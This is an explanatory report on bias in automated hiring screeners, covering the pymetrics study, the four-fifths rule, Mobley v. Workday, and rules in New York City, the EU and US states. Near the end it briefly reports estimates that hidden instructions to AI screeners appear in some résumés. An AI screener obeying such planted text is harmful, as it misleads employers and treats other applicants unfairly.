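Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. It recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position.

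The study shows what can happen when one vendor screens real applicants for many employers. Because no part of this process used a résumé or a language model, the study can't show how language models judge written applications.

Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications and nobody could read them all. That assumption is probably right for most applicants, but the researchers didn't see what employers did with the recommendations.

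### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, checks for adverse impact by comparing selection rates. If *s*<sub>g</sub> is the share of a group's applicants that an employer selects, and *s*<sub>max</sub> is the share for the most-selected group, the impact ratio is

$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}.$$

A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. The difference must also be statistically significant, since a ratio based on few applicants can easily fall below 0.8 by chance.

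The result depends on which applications go into the calculation. Suppose a vendor screens Black and White applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 28 of 100 (28%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 268 of 500 (53.6%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 1.00 |

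Both jobs fail the rule. The finance job has the weaker statistical evidence, but the difference is still significant. Across both groups, the software recommended 188 of 500 applicants, or 37.6%, so the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.28}{\sqrt{0.376\times0.624\times\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx2.2,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. When the vendor adds the two jobs together, Black applicants come out ahead, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. White applicants then have a ratio of 0.90, so neither group falls below 0.8.

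### Racial gaps in the pymetrics records

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so every group passes. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result.

Applying the rule to each position separately, as US guidelines do, gives different results. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, against Asian applicants in 5.3%, and against Hispanic and White applicants in under 1% each. These percentages are corrected for testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. The correction is meant to limit false alarms to about one in twenty flagged positions, but they are probably somewhat more common because the test compares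 each group with whichever group happened to do best.

The positions that failed for Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives this figure as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives another 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

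Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some affected applicants and positions, particularly where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

These gaps are many times larger than most in paired tests of language models, but they measure something different. The pymetrics records show that the software recommended some groups less often, but not why. The groups may have differed in their experience with computer games, for example, or in how closely their play resembled that of current staff. The company tried to remove group differences from each model before using it, so the cause isn't obvious.

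A paired test can show that a screener treats names differently, but not what happens to the people who apply. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names but accepted so many profiles from both groups that its impact ratio was about 0.98, easily passing the four-fifths rule. A screener that ignores names can still fail the rule.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their finding of unequal outcomes in 10.6% of positions with an estimate, from Kline and colleagues' experiment, that applicants with Black names faced discrimination in 7% of jobs. The second figure measures unequal treatment, so the comparison can't show whether the games were fairer than other ways of screening. The Bommasani study also doesn't support Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias", because nobody recorded whom these employers would have chosen without the tools.

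Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it isn't necessarily illegal. An employer can defend a selection method by showing that it serves a business need, and the other side can reply that a less discriminatory method would have met that need equally well. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the games predicted job performance, so their study can't be used to resolve either question.

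### The same applicant, rejected repeatedly

The records can also be used to test the theory that a shared screener shuts the same people out everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figures would be about 3% (0.418<sup>4</sup>) and 0.02% (0.418<sup>10</sup>). Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's own rejection rate. Rejection from every position was more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

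One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in later applications. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so two applications to different companies could get exactly the same score. Few applicants ran into this. The study also counts positions rather than employers, so some of the repeated rejections may have come from a single company.

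For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues re-analysed data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which screening software and staff varied by company. They treated fictitious résumés with the same name and personal details as one applicant. Rejections matched the baseline expected if companies decided independently, and the researchers conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

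This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who never share software will often reject the same weak candidates. The excess could come from the shared vendor, differences between applicants, or both.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models would have recommended each of them, but people apply to only some positions. In a simulation where applicants chose among positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they had to send 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

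### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI screening also concerns a vendor, the HR software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and got none. Four others over 40 have joined him with similar accounts. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some of Mobley's rejections came within hours, and the plaintiffs argue that the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race.

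Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed tools, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The complaint also mentions a connection to pymetrics, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday told the court that the connection only gives employers access to other companies' AI features.

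The central claim is disparate impact, the legal term for discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that causes adverse impact. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, in July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, any vendor that counts as an agent can itself be liable, even though its customers make the final decisions.

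In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, so other applicants over 40 could receive notice and join. At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that they shared a common grievance. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, although two federal appeals courts have adopted that reading in other cases. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that she refused an immediate appeal in July, so a higher court could still overturn her ruling later.

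On 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, including those of people who live and applied outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs the tools from its California headquarters. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who argues that the software can infer illness from employment gaps. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

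No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. The company's own bias tests might be the most direct evidence, but attorney-client privilege prevents the plaintiffs from seeing them, according to Law360's summary for 1 June.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In its response of 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

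Workday says the plaintiffs who gave statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, their rejections alone are weak evidence that the software is biased, but a few applicants' experiences can't rule out bias either. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on and off, which requires knowing the applicants' ages.

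### What New York City makes employers measure

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist its judgement of candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

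The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratio compares selection rates if the tool accepts or rejects people, and the share of each group scoring above the median if it gives scores. The median comparison can miss a gap among the top scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, a group could have half its members above the median and still get almost no interviews.

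The law doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may then be easier to sue under other laws. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the main issues in Mobley's case.

Vendors may give auditors data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to combine all of this data. When they combined data in the same way, pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule. They recommend calculating the ratio separately for each position.

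Few employers appear to publish audits. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool doesn't substantially assist decisions doesn't have to publish either. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

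The New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

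### Rules in the EU, California and Colorado

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

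Bommasani and colleagues give the original Act's starting date for these duties, 2 August 2026. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. Existing European law on discrimination and data protection applies in the meantime.

California's rules on automated hiring tools, issued under its civil rights law, took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that employers can be liable for discrimination through these tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. Employers don't have to test for bias, but they have a reason to, because a court can consider whether they tested and how they responded to the results. Outsiders may still not learn those results, as Workday's success in keeping its tests private shows.

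Larger businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions such as hiring must comply with separate California privacy rules by 1 January 2027. They must notify applicants before using a tool and explain on request how it reached its result. Applicants can opt out in some cases, but an employer doesn't have to offer this if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and makes sure that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

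Colorado's original AI law would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that it was due to take effect at the end of June. In May, the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 and focuses on telling applicants about automated tools, explaining adverse decisions and giving people a chance to have a human review them. In Connecticut, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

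A 2025 federal executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues say the order's effect on employment policy is unclear. If federal agencies bring fewer disparate-impact cases, enforcement will depend more on state rules and private lawsuits like Mobley's.

### AI-written applications and the law

Employers report receiving more applications, but they provide less information about how many were written by AI. Stanford HAI cites a *Washington Post* report that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, a rise it attributes partly to AI tools and partly to a shortage of jobs. According to testimony in the Workday case, more than 356 million applications went through the company's recruiting software in 2024, compared with more than 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications per offer. Few of the Swiss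 firms in AMOSA's survey check whether applicants used AI. In 2025, *The New York Times* reported estimates that hidden instructions to screeners appear in about 1% of résumés at the hiring platform Greenhouse and about 10% at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup.

None of the rules described here specifically covers a screener that favours one AI model's writing over another's, or AI writing over human writing. Discrimination law protects characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not an applicant's choice of chatbot. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to record how applicants wrote their applications. The EU's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate might apply to a strong preference of this kind, but it doesn't mention writing tools.

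A preference for model-written text could still break discrimination law if some groups use models less than others. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women use a writer model, a gap as large as the one in the Danish survey of ChatGPT use. If the screener accepts 50% of model-written applications and 25% of the rest, its selection rates are

$$\text{men: }0.6\times0.50+0.4\times0.25=40\%,\qquad\text{women: }0.4\times0.50+0.6\times0.25=35\%.$$

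Women's impact ratio is 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though writing without AI halves an applicant's chances. At these rates of AI use, the screener would have to accept AI-written applications more than three and a half times as often as others before women's ratio fell below 0.8.

An audit of selection rates by sex and race would therefore reveal a preference for AI writing only if it were extreme. An employer could detect a smaller preference by testing its screener on the same applicants with letters written by people and by different AI models.
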